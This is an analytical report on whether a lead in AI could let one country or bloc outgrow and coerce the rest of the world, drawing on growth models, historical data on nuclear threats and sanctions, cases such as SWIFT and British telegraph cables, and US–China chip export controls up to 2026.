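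- Yearly change in x = λₓx + βz
- Yearly change in z = ρx + λ_z z

Each λ is the rate at which one of the gaps would grow on its own. It is negative if the follower tends to catch up, and λₓ is positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the gap. β measures how much developers learn from wide use of their AI, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. The lead grows without limit if λₓ + λ_z is positive or if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z.

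Suppose both λs are −0.2, so that each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than the product of the λs, 0.04, and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows. In that case, if the gaps in quality and use start out equal, a twofold income lead becomes fourfold after seven years and sixteenfold after fourteen. The lead can grow this way without an intelligence explosion, provided there is enough learning from use to outpace imitation.

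A hardware shortage slows the leader but may not stop the follower from falling further behind. If the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres, it can use more AI, learn more from that use and earn still more. Sytsma calls the result a moat, because the poorer bloc can't afford to match the investment.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. The gap eventually closed in about a fifth of them, and in about half the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. He drew λₓ evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so in roughly 2,500 runs he assumed from the start that a lead in AI quality reinforces itself. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so runs, about one in twenty, reached a gap that large. Extreme dominance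 in this model therefore depends mostly on an intelligence explosion, though the slower routes can also lead to it.

The equations also hold the strength of catch-up constant. Sytsma acknowledges that if imitation got easier as the gap widened, some leads that grow forever in the model would level off at a large but finite size.

He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A medium-strength package of measures that restricted the leader's hardware and slowed its research prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but only 6.2% of cases with one. It is unclear how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would impose such measures unless it held a chokepoint.

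### How size could become pressure

A much larger economy doesn't automatically give a state control over others. Sytsma says that calling an economic advantage decisive "is not a claim about coercive dominance", and the leader Davidson describes could produce nearly all of the world's output without demanding anything of anyone. The economist Albert Hirschman explained part of how economic strength can become control in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that a country gains influence over a trading partner if interrupting their trade would hurt the partner more.

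When two economies differ greatly in size, the smaller one is likely to depend more on trade between them. If country A produces 50 and country B produces 5, and B sells A goods worth 0.5, those sales equal 10% of B's output and 1% of A's. A could threaten to close its market unless B repealed its tax on A's technology firms. If A's economy then grew tenfold while B's stayed the same size, the same trade would equal 0.1% of A's output, and A would lose very little by carrying out the threat.

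A could apply pressure in other ways. It could outbid B for gas, copper or chips, then offer to leave some for B in return for a concession. It could lend to B's government and agree to renew the loan only on political conditions. A's automated factories could undercut B's until they closed. This would be competition and involve no demand, but B would then depend on A's goods, and A could threaten to withhold them.

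Outgrowing other countries is in tension with coercing them. A leader that wants to stop others copying its technology has to restrict trade, but a country that no longer trades with the leader loses nothing when the leader closes its market. To keep its leverage, the leader has to go on supplying things that other countries need and can't learn to make. Renting out AI over the internet may come closest, since customers get the work without the model, but Forethought points out that they can still train their own models on its answers.

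### Whether the others could copy the leader

Davidson is most troubled by the objection that rivals could copy the leader's technology. After OpenAI announced o1, a model that improves its answers by reasoning for longer, other developers found such systems much easier to build. Foreign engineers can also buy a robot and take it apart to copy it.

He also thinks the leader's own firms would spread the technology. American companies would have abundant AI labour, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere. A German manufacturer could hire American AI to tell its staff how to build robots in its existing plant. If several American firms competed for the contract, much of the profit might stay in Germany. The robots would stay there too, and could build more robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that made the United States richer,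 and might lose the customers to China.

Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks a US-led bloc that excludes authoritarian countries is the most likely to try, by extending today's export controls on chips. The members would have reason to worry about each other, because if countries with 51% of world output can leave the other 49% behind, a majority within the winning bloc can later do the same to the rest of it. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, but the smaller allies would be relying on promises that become harder to believe as the lead grows.

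A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that spies and imitators work at human speed, so in an intelligence explosion whatever they copied would soon be out of date, as a stolen model would. Even a small nation might then outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it. But this argument assumes the followers have no capable AI of their own to help them copy.

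### Ding's case for diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that inventing a technology first brings economic leadership. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that great powers have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machine tools or computers, through many industries at home. This takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Germany had the stronger chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine-based manufacturing more widely. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which used computers across more of its economy.

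If AI follows this pattern, having the best model for a year or two would make very little difference. A rival with a slightly worse model could grow faster if its hospitals, factories and ministries learned to use it sooner.

AI could spread faster than the decades Ding describes. Scarce skills slowed the spread of earlier technologies, but a firm without engineers could rent artificial ones. This would speed up adoption in any country that could rent them. Even if Ding is right, the country that spreads AI best might dominate, and it need not be the one that invented it. In Sytsma's model, the gap in use, z, can start a runaway lead even if the two blocs' AI is equally good. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the two largest economies. In its simulation, the United States stays ahead while AI assists workers, and China gains once AI agents produce independently.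 This is weak evidence about China because it comes from one model with untested assumptions.

### Work that AI cannot speed up

Many economists expect a few hard-to-automate tasks to hold back the rest of the economy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a task as a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either doing unlimited amounts of that task or getting unlimited value from doing slightly more of it. Physical work is the usual candidate, since fixing a pipe may be harder for a robot than writing a contract is for an AI.

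A simple formula for tasks that substitute poorly for one another is

output = 1 / (0.7/M + 0.3/H)

where AI does the tasks that make up 70% of the economy with productivity M, and humans do the other 30% with productivity H. Both start at 1. If AI becomes ten times as productive, output rises 2.7 times. If it becomes infinitely productive, output rises only 3.3 times, because everything waits for the humans. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which such weak links slow growth even when AI can automate both production and research.

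The same paper describes a reply by Davidson and colleagues, who find that growth can still explode if automation reaches new tasks quickly enough. In the formula above, the ceiling on output rises from 3.3 times to 10 times if AI takes over 90% of the work, and to 100 times at 99%. The dispute is therefore about how fast AI gains new abilities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that many models of the AI feedback loop don't address this, because they measure research in units of efficiency and so blur the difference between doing a task more efficiently and being able to do it at all.

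Bottlenecks also protect other countries less than one might expect, because the leader's economic share still depends a lot on who else can use the technology. If the leader starts with 25% of world output and grows to the ceiling of 3.3 times its starting level while other countries' output stays flat, it ends up with about 53%. If their output rises by two-thirds, the leader's share is 40%, and if their output grows by the same factor as the leader's, its share stays at 25%.

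### What AI has added to output so far

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows growth far below the rates in these models. AI News' *White House predicts AI growth with comparison industrial and artificial intelligence revolutions* (2026) reports a White House estimate that AI investment raised US GDP by 1.3% in the first half of 2025. Even if the United States gained that much on the rest of the world every six months, it would need more than 40 years to raise its share of world output from a quarter to half. Building a data centre also counts towards GDP whether or not the AI in it makes anyone more productive, so the figure is weak evidence of AI replacing labour.

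Forecasts of AI's productivity gains vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects modest gains over ten years, while Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread adoption could eventually raise world output by 7% over a decade. If the leader alone gained 7%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to about 26.3%. Supporters of the growth argument can fairly answer that their models are about AI that replaces workers, while these forecasts are about AI that helps them. The forecasts are therefore evidence against rapid dominance from today's systems, but much weaker evidence about systems that could run a factory alone.

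The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the industrial revolution, when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and refers to "American AI dominance". Anthropic (2025), however, found that AI use correlates strongly with national income. Singapore uses 4.6 times as much as expected from its population and Canada 2.9 times, though neither country leads in building frontier models. If productivity gains follow use, the widening gap may be between rich and poor countries, and the poor ones would be the most exposed to a larger economy's threats.

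## The historical record of coercion by technically superior states

Nobody has yet held the kind of AI lead that the theories and growth models describe. But states have held large leads in other technologies, and political scientists have counted how often their threats won concessions. In most counts, between a fifth and a half of threats succeeded, depending on the kind of threat and how researchers defined success.

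### Nuclear threats

A state with nuclear weapons can do harm that a state without them cannot match, so nuclear threats are a good test of whether superior power brings compliance. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's book on nuclear coercion, uses a dataset of 210 compellent threats of military force from 1918 to 2001. It counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

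Threats by nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other challengers. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and the target had none, the rate was only 16%. The difference between nuclear and other challengers is no longer statistically significant once Sechser and Fuhrmann adjust for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, so the results don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they give no sign that the weapons help either. Sechser and Fuhrmann got the same result when they also counted partial compliance and cases with limited fighting.

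One explanation for why nuclear weapons do little to help states coerce others is that a bomb cannot seize a province or free a hostage, and dropping one would do a state far more political harm than most of its demands are worth. North Korea refused to return the American ship Pueblo in 1968, and Iran refused to release the embassy hostages in 1979, though neither had nuclear weapons and both could have complied without much harm to their security.

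Critics reply that a success rate is a poor measure of power. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives the example of strong states that demand 90% of whatever is in dispute and weak states that demand 30%. If targets accept half of each group's demands, both groups have the same success rate, but the strong states get three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states were fighting over more important things, and found that 51% of their demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other states. This answers part of the objection, but the amount of territory demanded can still vary greatly. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* adds that ambitious states and states in dangerous places are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could also distort the comparison.

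The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found instead that states with nuclear superiority are more likely to win crises, a result he defends in another post on Duck of Minerva. His data come from a general list of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85% of those crises involved no coercive threat. Studies that use such lists can also count winning a war as winning a crisis. For example, they can count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, even though coercion failed because Iraq ignored the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight.

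Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both sides of this debate neglect how states get into crises. A target that sees a confrontation coming and expects to lose will usually back out early. The targets that remain are well matched with their challengers, so the nuclear balance does not predict who wins. A target surprised by a threat had no chance to back out, so a large nuclear advantage should help in those cases. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), found that nuclear compellence succeeded 30% of the time overall.

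### Economic sanctions

Sanctions are a closer parallel to withholding AI models or chips. The best-known study is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, whose 1990 edition covers 115 cases since 1914. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the coercing state achieved its aim, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. By this measure, sanctions succeeded in 34% of cases.

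Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 claimed successes and accepted only five. He judged that force or the threat of force had decided 18, that the target had made no real concession in eight, that six were not sanctions cases, and that three were impossible to judge. For example, Hufbauer and his colleagues credited sanctions with making Greece back down in 1925, when the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and sent warships.

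Scholars disagree about what made Britain and France withdraw from Suez in 1956, so they classify the case differently. Hufbauer and his colleagues list the withdrawal as a success for American economic pressure, while Pape attributes it to a Soviet nuclear threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann list it among the Soviet Union's successful threats, but say it is unclear how much the nuclear weapons mattered. Britain was running out of dollars, and the United States was blocking help until Britain withdrew, so the economic explanation seems at least as good as Pape's.

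Elliott replied that she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, usually alongside other measures, and had never claimed that sanctions produced it alone. Pape responded in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, but the two were largely answering different questions. Pape's standard suits the claim that a state could make others comply just by cutting them off from AI, while Elliott's suits the weaker claim that control of AI would add to a state's other means of pressure.

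The economic pain that sanctions cause is also a poor predictor of compliance. Yoto Yotov, an economist who helped build the Global Sanctions Database, told The New York Times in 2022 that sanctions are very painful economically but do not necessarily achieve their goals.

### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Pape and Hufbauer both studied mostly sanctions that a state had imposed, which leaves out many of the cases in which coercion works best. Suppose country A threatens country B with sanctions that would do B 10 units of harm. If giving in would do B 6 units of harm and B believes the threat, B gives in and A never imposes the sanctions. If giving in would do B 15 units of harm, B refuses and A has to impose them. A sample of imposed sanctions therefore includes too many targets that refuse to give in.

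*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) compares threatened and imposed sanctions in 195 cases where the United States wanted another country to open its markets, improve labour standards or protect the environment. American law required officials to make their threats openly in these disputes. The United States never imposed sanctions in 69% of the cases. The target made significant concessions in two-thirds of the cases without sanctions, but in only 42% of those where the United States imposed them. The gap was largest for labour standards, where threats alone worked 58% of the time and none of the seven imposed sanctions worked.

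A much larger dataset shows the same pattern, though less strongly. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases. If negotiated settlements count as successes, threats worked in 262 of the 567 cases that ended without sanctions (46%), while imposed sanctions worked in 314 of 845 (37%).

| Data | Cases | Success rate | What counts as success |
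|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann, nuclear challengers | 49 | 20% | Full compliance without force |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann, other challengers | 193 | 32% | Full compliance without force |
| *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, 1990 edition | 115 | 34% | Aim at least partly achieved, with a contribution from sanctions |
| Pape | The same 115 | 4% | Significant concession with no better explanation than sanctions |
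| Drezner, threat only | 135 | 67% | Significant concession |
| Drezner, sanctions imposed | 60 | 42% | Significant concession |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412 | 27% | Partial or full concession |
| Morgan and colleagues, relaxed | 1,412 | 41% | As above, or a negotiated settlement |

Drezner's high rates probably would not carry over to demands about security, because all his cases were economic or regulatory disputes with the United States. Almost half of Morgan and colleagues' cases are trade disputes. Their rates in the table include cases with unknown outcomes as failures, and excluding them raises the strict rate to 37.5%.

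Even these datasets miss private threats that the target quietly obeyed, and cases where the target gave way before anyone threatened it. Both omissions make coercion look less effective than it is. But governments may also avoid making threats they expect to fail, which would make coercion look more effective than it is, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Weaponised interdependence and SWIFT

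The statistics do little to explain how a technical lead becomes pressure. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) offers an explanation based on the shape of networks. A bank or internet company joining a network gains most by connecting where others are already connected, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

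Both effects require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let the government use it. A government can watch others only if it can make the hub's operator hand over data. It can cut someone off only if it can order the exclusion and the target has nowhere else to go. The United States has been able to watch a great deal of internet traffic because so much of it passes through American companies. It had much less legal power to order those companies to disconnect foreigners, and its long-standing policy of keeping the internet open also held it back.

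Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly used subpoenas to obtain records from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia. Newspapers exposed the programme in 2006. SWIFT then stopped storing messages sent within Europe in the United States, but American access continued under a 2010 agreement with the European Union.

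In 2012, the United States and the EU used SWIFT as a chokepoint against Iran. While Congress was considering sanctions against SWIFT, the EU adopted a regulation that obliged SWIFT to disconnect about 30 Iranian banks. Together with an oil embargo and other financial sanctions, the disconnection helped to cut Iran's oil exports by roughly half. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger treat such pressure on private firms as a normal part of coercion, useful where a government has little direct leverage over the state it wants to influence.

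In a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its nuclear programme as demanded, and SWIFT then reconnected most of the Iranian banks it had cut off. This is one of the best examples of economic coercion working against a determined opponent. But Iran also won a concession, because the United States accepted limited uranium enrichment after earlier wanting Iran to stop enrichment altogether.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again, this time against the EU's wishes. Iran responded by enriching more uranium, having learned that compliance might not end the pressure. This is the problem of assurance that Schelling described. European governments set up their own payment channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before they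 closed it in 2023. Its failure shows that a financial hub is hard to replace, even for rich countries that want to replace it.

### Britain's telegraph cables

In 1892, British companies and the British government owned about two-thirds of the world's undersea telegraph cables. London had the capital to finance cables, and British firms had most of the factories and ships for making and laying them. British merchants also dominated the trade in gutta-percha, a South-East Asian tree latex that was then the only good insulator for undersea cables. Messages between two foreign countries often passed through British stations because no other route was as fast or cheap.

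The cable companies were private, but the British government subsidised cables of strategic value and attached conditions. Official messages had priority, companies could not employ foreigners at the stations, and the government could take over the lines in wartime. It also paid for extra routes. By 1911, its defence planners reckoned that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain.

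Other governments noticed their dependence when Britain censored cables to southern Africa during the Boer War of 1899–1902, delaying or stopping foreign messages as well as British ones. Germany and France invested in their own cables. But when Britain declared war on Germany in August 1914, a British ship cut the German cables in the English Channel within hours. Germany had to rely on radio, which anyone could overhear, and on neutral countries' cables, some of which ran through Britain.

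In January 1917, the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. One copy travelled over an American diplomatic line that passed through London, where British codebreakers read it. The telegram's publication helped bring the United States into the war.

Britain found it harder to cut off Germany's trade. The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that the Admiralty had planned to wreck Germany's economy quickly by denying it British communications, shipping and finance. In his account, the cabinet approved the plan in 1914 but soon backed away from it because it was hurting British merchants and angering the United States. Other historians doubt that the plan was that definite.

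Britain's control faded as others found substitutes. The United States promoted its own cable and radio companies after the war, partly to escape British supervision. In the late 1920s, short-wave radio could carry messages between continents for much less than cable. It took so much business from Britain's cable companies that the government arranged their merger with the main radio company in 1929.

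The cables gave Britain about half a century of influence over world communications, but there is little evidence that it used them to make other states meet particular demands. It mostly used them to read messages and, in wartime, to cut off its enemies' communications.

### American encryption controls

In the early 1990s, American companies led the software market. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition that firms could export only with a licence, mainly so that its intelligence agencies could read foreign messages. It let companies export weak encryption fairly easily, usually with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. Netscape therefore sold a browser with 128-bit keys at home and one with 40-bit keys abroad. The international version of Lotus Notes used 64-bit keys but gave the National Security Agency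 a way to recover 24 of the bits, so the agency had to guess only the other 40.

In 1996, the US government offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. The offer had the form of coercion, with a demand and a condition for relief, but its target was American industry. Washington also urged other governments to adopt key recovery, but most declined.

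Forty-bit encryption soon became too weak to sell. In 1995, a French researcher broke a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Foreign customers had good reason to buy elsewhere, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

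The controls were also hard to enforce. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991. Supporters later exported its source code legally as a printed book, then scanned the pages in Europe. A US appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code was protected speech, although it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. That September, the Clinton administration announced that it would allow companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length once the products had been reviewed. The new rules took effect in January 2000.

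The controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption by several years and cost American firms money. They also weakened everyone's security. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported the old export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

### What made leverage last or fade

*International Power* (2025) models leverage as the result of a target's inability to change suppliers quickly. Countries plan their trade in advance, and when a dispute arises, one can threaten to stop exports before the other can adjust. In an invented example, a cut-off costs the target 10 a month and finding a new supplier takes a year. Refusing a demand then costs 120, so the target might accept a demand that would cost it 50. If it can switch in four months, it should refuse, because refusing costs only 40. Even if switching takes a year, it should refuse if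 it expects two more demands of the same size, because giving in to all three would cost 150.

How quickly a target can switch to an alternative depends on what the coercer controls. Anyone who knew the mathematics could write encryption software, whereas a new cable network took years to build and a payment network needs thousands of banks to join. Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, argues that a state needs a near-monopoly to control a chokepoint. The dollar is used in nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions, and one American firm, Nvidia, has over 85% of the market for AI chips. Britain had only two-thirds of the cables, and its rivals could sometimes use other routes.

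Each use of coercive leverage also gives other states a reason to look for alternatives. Russia and China both built payment messaging systems after seeing what the United States could do with SWIFT. These systems have not replaced SWIFT, but a government that expects to need its leverage in a major crisis might do well to use it sparingly before then.

All these threats were limited by the harm that carrying them out would do to the coercer. Using nuclear weapons would have been too damaging to the coercer for the threat to be believable, Britain's merchants needed the trade that the Admiralty wanted to stop, and American software firms lobbied against rules that reduced their sales. Retaliation can add to the harm. Farrell's 2025 essay *The Weaponized World Economy* warns that other powers now have chokepoints to use against the United States. China's hold on rare earths is the obvious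 example.

Smaller demands probably work better, but the evidence is mixed. In Hufbauer and his colleagues' data, sanctions seeking modest policy changes succeeded 33% of the time and those seeking major ones 25%. Sanctions meant to bring down governments had the highest success rate, at 52%, but Pape attributes nine of the eleven successes to force, including American-backed coups.

The evidence on whether allies help sanctions succeed is also mixed. By Morgan and colleagues' strict definition, multilateral sanctions succeeded 51% of the time and unilateral ones 31%. However, Drezner (2000) notes in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* that repeated tests on earlier data had found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one. Coalitions may take on harder cases, and their members are often tempted to resume trade. Cooperation probably matters most when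 allies could supply what the sanctions withhold. The encryption controls could not work while European firms sold strong encryption products. In 2018, however, the United States could act through SWIFT without European support because European banks depended on access to dollars.

### How far the record applies to AI

Access to a model over the internet resembles SWIFT. Customers send their work through the provider's computers, so a government with enough legal power over the provider could monitor customers or cut them off. An open-weight model is more like encryption software, since anyone can copy it and no government can take it back. Compute, like the cables, is physical, expensive and slow to replace, which is why recent American controls have concentrated on chips.

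The nuclear record is a poor guide to threats to withdraw access to AI models. A government can withdraw a model from one ministry for a week and then restore it, so the threat is much more believable than a threat to destroy a city. The sanctions data are more relevant, and they suggest that such threats would often win small concessions but usually fail to win large ones. The nuclear record is a better comparison for threats of an AI-enabled attack, because the attacker would face retaliation and outrage, as a nuclear attacker would. The record of cyber coercion may be closer still. The surprise threats Downes and Glaser describe might also become more common if AI capabilities jumped suddenly and targets had no time to avoid a confrontation.

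The most serious flaw in the analogy is that no case in these datasets involves a lead that compounds. Britain's rivals could expect its advantage in cables to shrink if they held out and invested. If AI speeds up its own development, a substitute that takes three years to build may be obsolete by the time it is ready. Past success rates could then be much too low as estimates for coercion with AI. They could also be too high, since a state with a compounding lead would find it harder to convince its target that complying will end the demands.

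America's nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 is perhaps the closest precedent for sole possession of a decisive new weapon, and other states were catching up. Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of threats by nuclear states include no American threats from those years. The monopoly was weaker than it looked, because the United States had only about a dozen bombs as late as 1947 and was sending most of its army home.

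## Documented cases of chips and minerals being withheld

Since 2022 the United States and China have each withheld AI hardware, or the materials for making it, from the other. These cases are more relevant to the argument about AI than those involving telegraph cables or encryption, but they can be hard to classify because the two governments have rarely said publicly what would lead them to lift the restrictions.

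### Who controls each step of the supply chain

Gallium and germanium go into some chips, and rare-earth elements go into the strong magnets in electric motors. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91% of them, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). A new mine in Australia or California therefore does little to reduce a country's dependence on China if the ore still has to be refined there.

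Chip factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet kind used for the most advanced chips, and American and Japanese firms make much of the other equipment. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, and South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory that goes with them. Data-centre operators then connect thousands of finished chips and either use them or rent them out.

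Most of the physical work thus happens outside the United States. American power over the supply chain comes largely from law, and depends on foreign firms obeying American rules.

### How a government enforces a control

An exporter of a controlled chip needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS may review applications case by case or under a presumption of denial, which means it normally refuses them. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need licences for goods others can buy freely. A listed firm could get round this by buying through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) explains that the affiliates rule of September 2025 closed this gap by covering any company at least 50% owned by listed ones.

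The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods made abroad. Suppose a Chinese firm designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. The chip never enters the United States, but TSMC makes it with American machines and software, so American law treats it as their "direct product" and TSMC needs a licence to deliver it. TSMC has good reason to comply because it could not easily run its factories without American suppliers. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

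BIS cannot tell from any of this where a chip goes after delivery. One proposal is to have each chip reply to a signed message from a trusted server and to time the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km from the server. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least about 45 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has been moved, because the network may have caused the delay, and a location check would not stop a Chinese company from renting a chip legally installed in Singapore.

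### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rule applied to chips that combined high processing power with a fast connection to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test a year later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it said the purpose was to restrict China's ability to obtain critical technologies for modernising its military. It did not offer to lift the controls if China changed a policy. The 2023 rule also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, and BIS had to repeat this in guidance of 31 May 2026.

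Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration banned its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, with the government taking 25%. Sales of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned. In January 2026 a BIS rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, replaced the presumption of denial for chips of the H200's class with case-by-case review. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped such sales would slow China's efforts to replace American chips.

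US policy towards other countries has been just as changeable. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, much like the hierarchy of access that The Economist sketched. Eighteen close allies could import chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and China and other arms-embargoed countries remained largely shut out. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains. BIS formally removed the rule only in November 2026.

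### Smuggled and rented chips

Many chips reached China anyway. In his 2025 *Written Testimony* to Congress, the policy analyst Gregory Allen described smugglers who heard that inspectors were coming, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and stuck the copies on other machines.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's compute. The lower end rests on indictments and press investigations, while the rest is an inference about undetected smuggling. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Both ranges are very wide, and the medians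 need not conflict because they cover different periods.

Chinese firms could also rent restricted chips in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas rental and 7% from smuggling.

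BIS acted against rental on 16 November 2026, with a rule that took effect three days later. The rule is meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. Suppliers now need a licence for chips they know are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Linked data centres count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already installed and data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

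Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing score as H100s. Renting that many today would be almost three times the threshold.

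Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer who rents chips to train models for a Chinese company. A supplier has to find out who ultimately controls a data centre's customers, and if the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This may deter large operators, but smugglers who forge serial numbers could presumably evade the rule by forging customer records too.

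### Whether the controls slowed China

China has far fewer good chips than its companies want. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, very generously, that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes 800,000 of them in 2025 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. The main cause is that SMIC, the Chinese firm that fabricates Huawei's chips, cannot buy the best lithography machines and must use an older manufacturing process. Those percentages imply that Nvidia's output would grow about twelvefold in two years, so they partly reflect a bold forecast. They also compare Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales, which China doesn't need to match to keep its own hospitals and ministries running.

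The effect on models is harder to isolate, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Yet DeepSeek's V3 came close to the best American models of its day, using chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the original 2022 controls. This result suggests that clever engineering can make up for some missing hardware, and that the gap in those controls set back Washington's effort.

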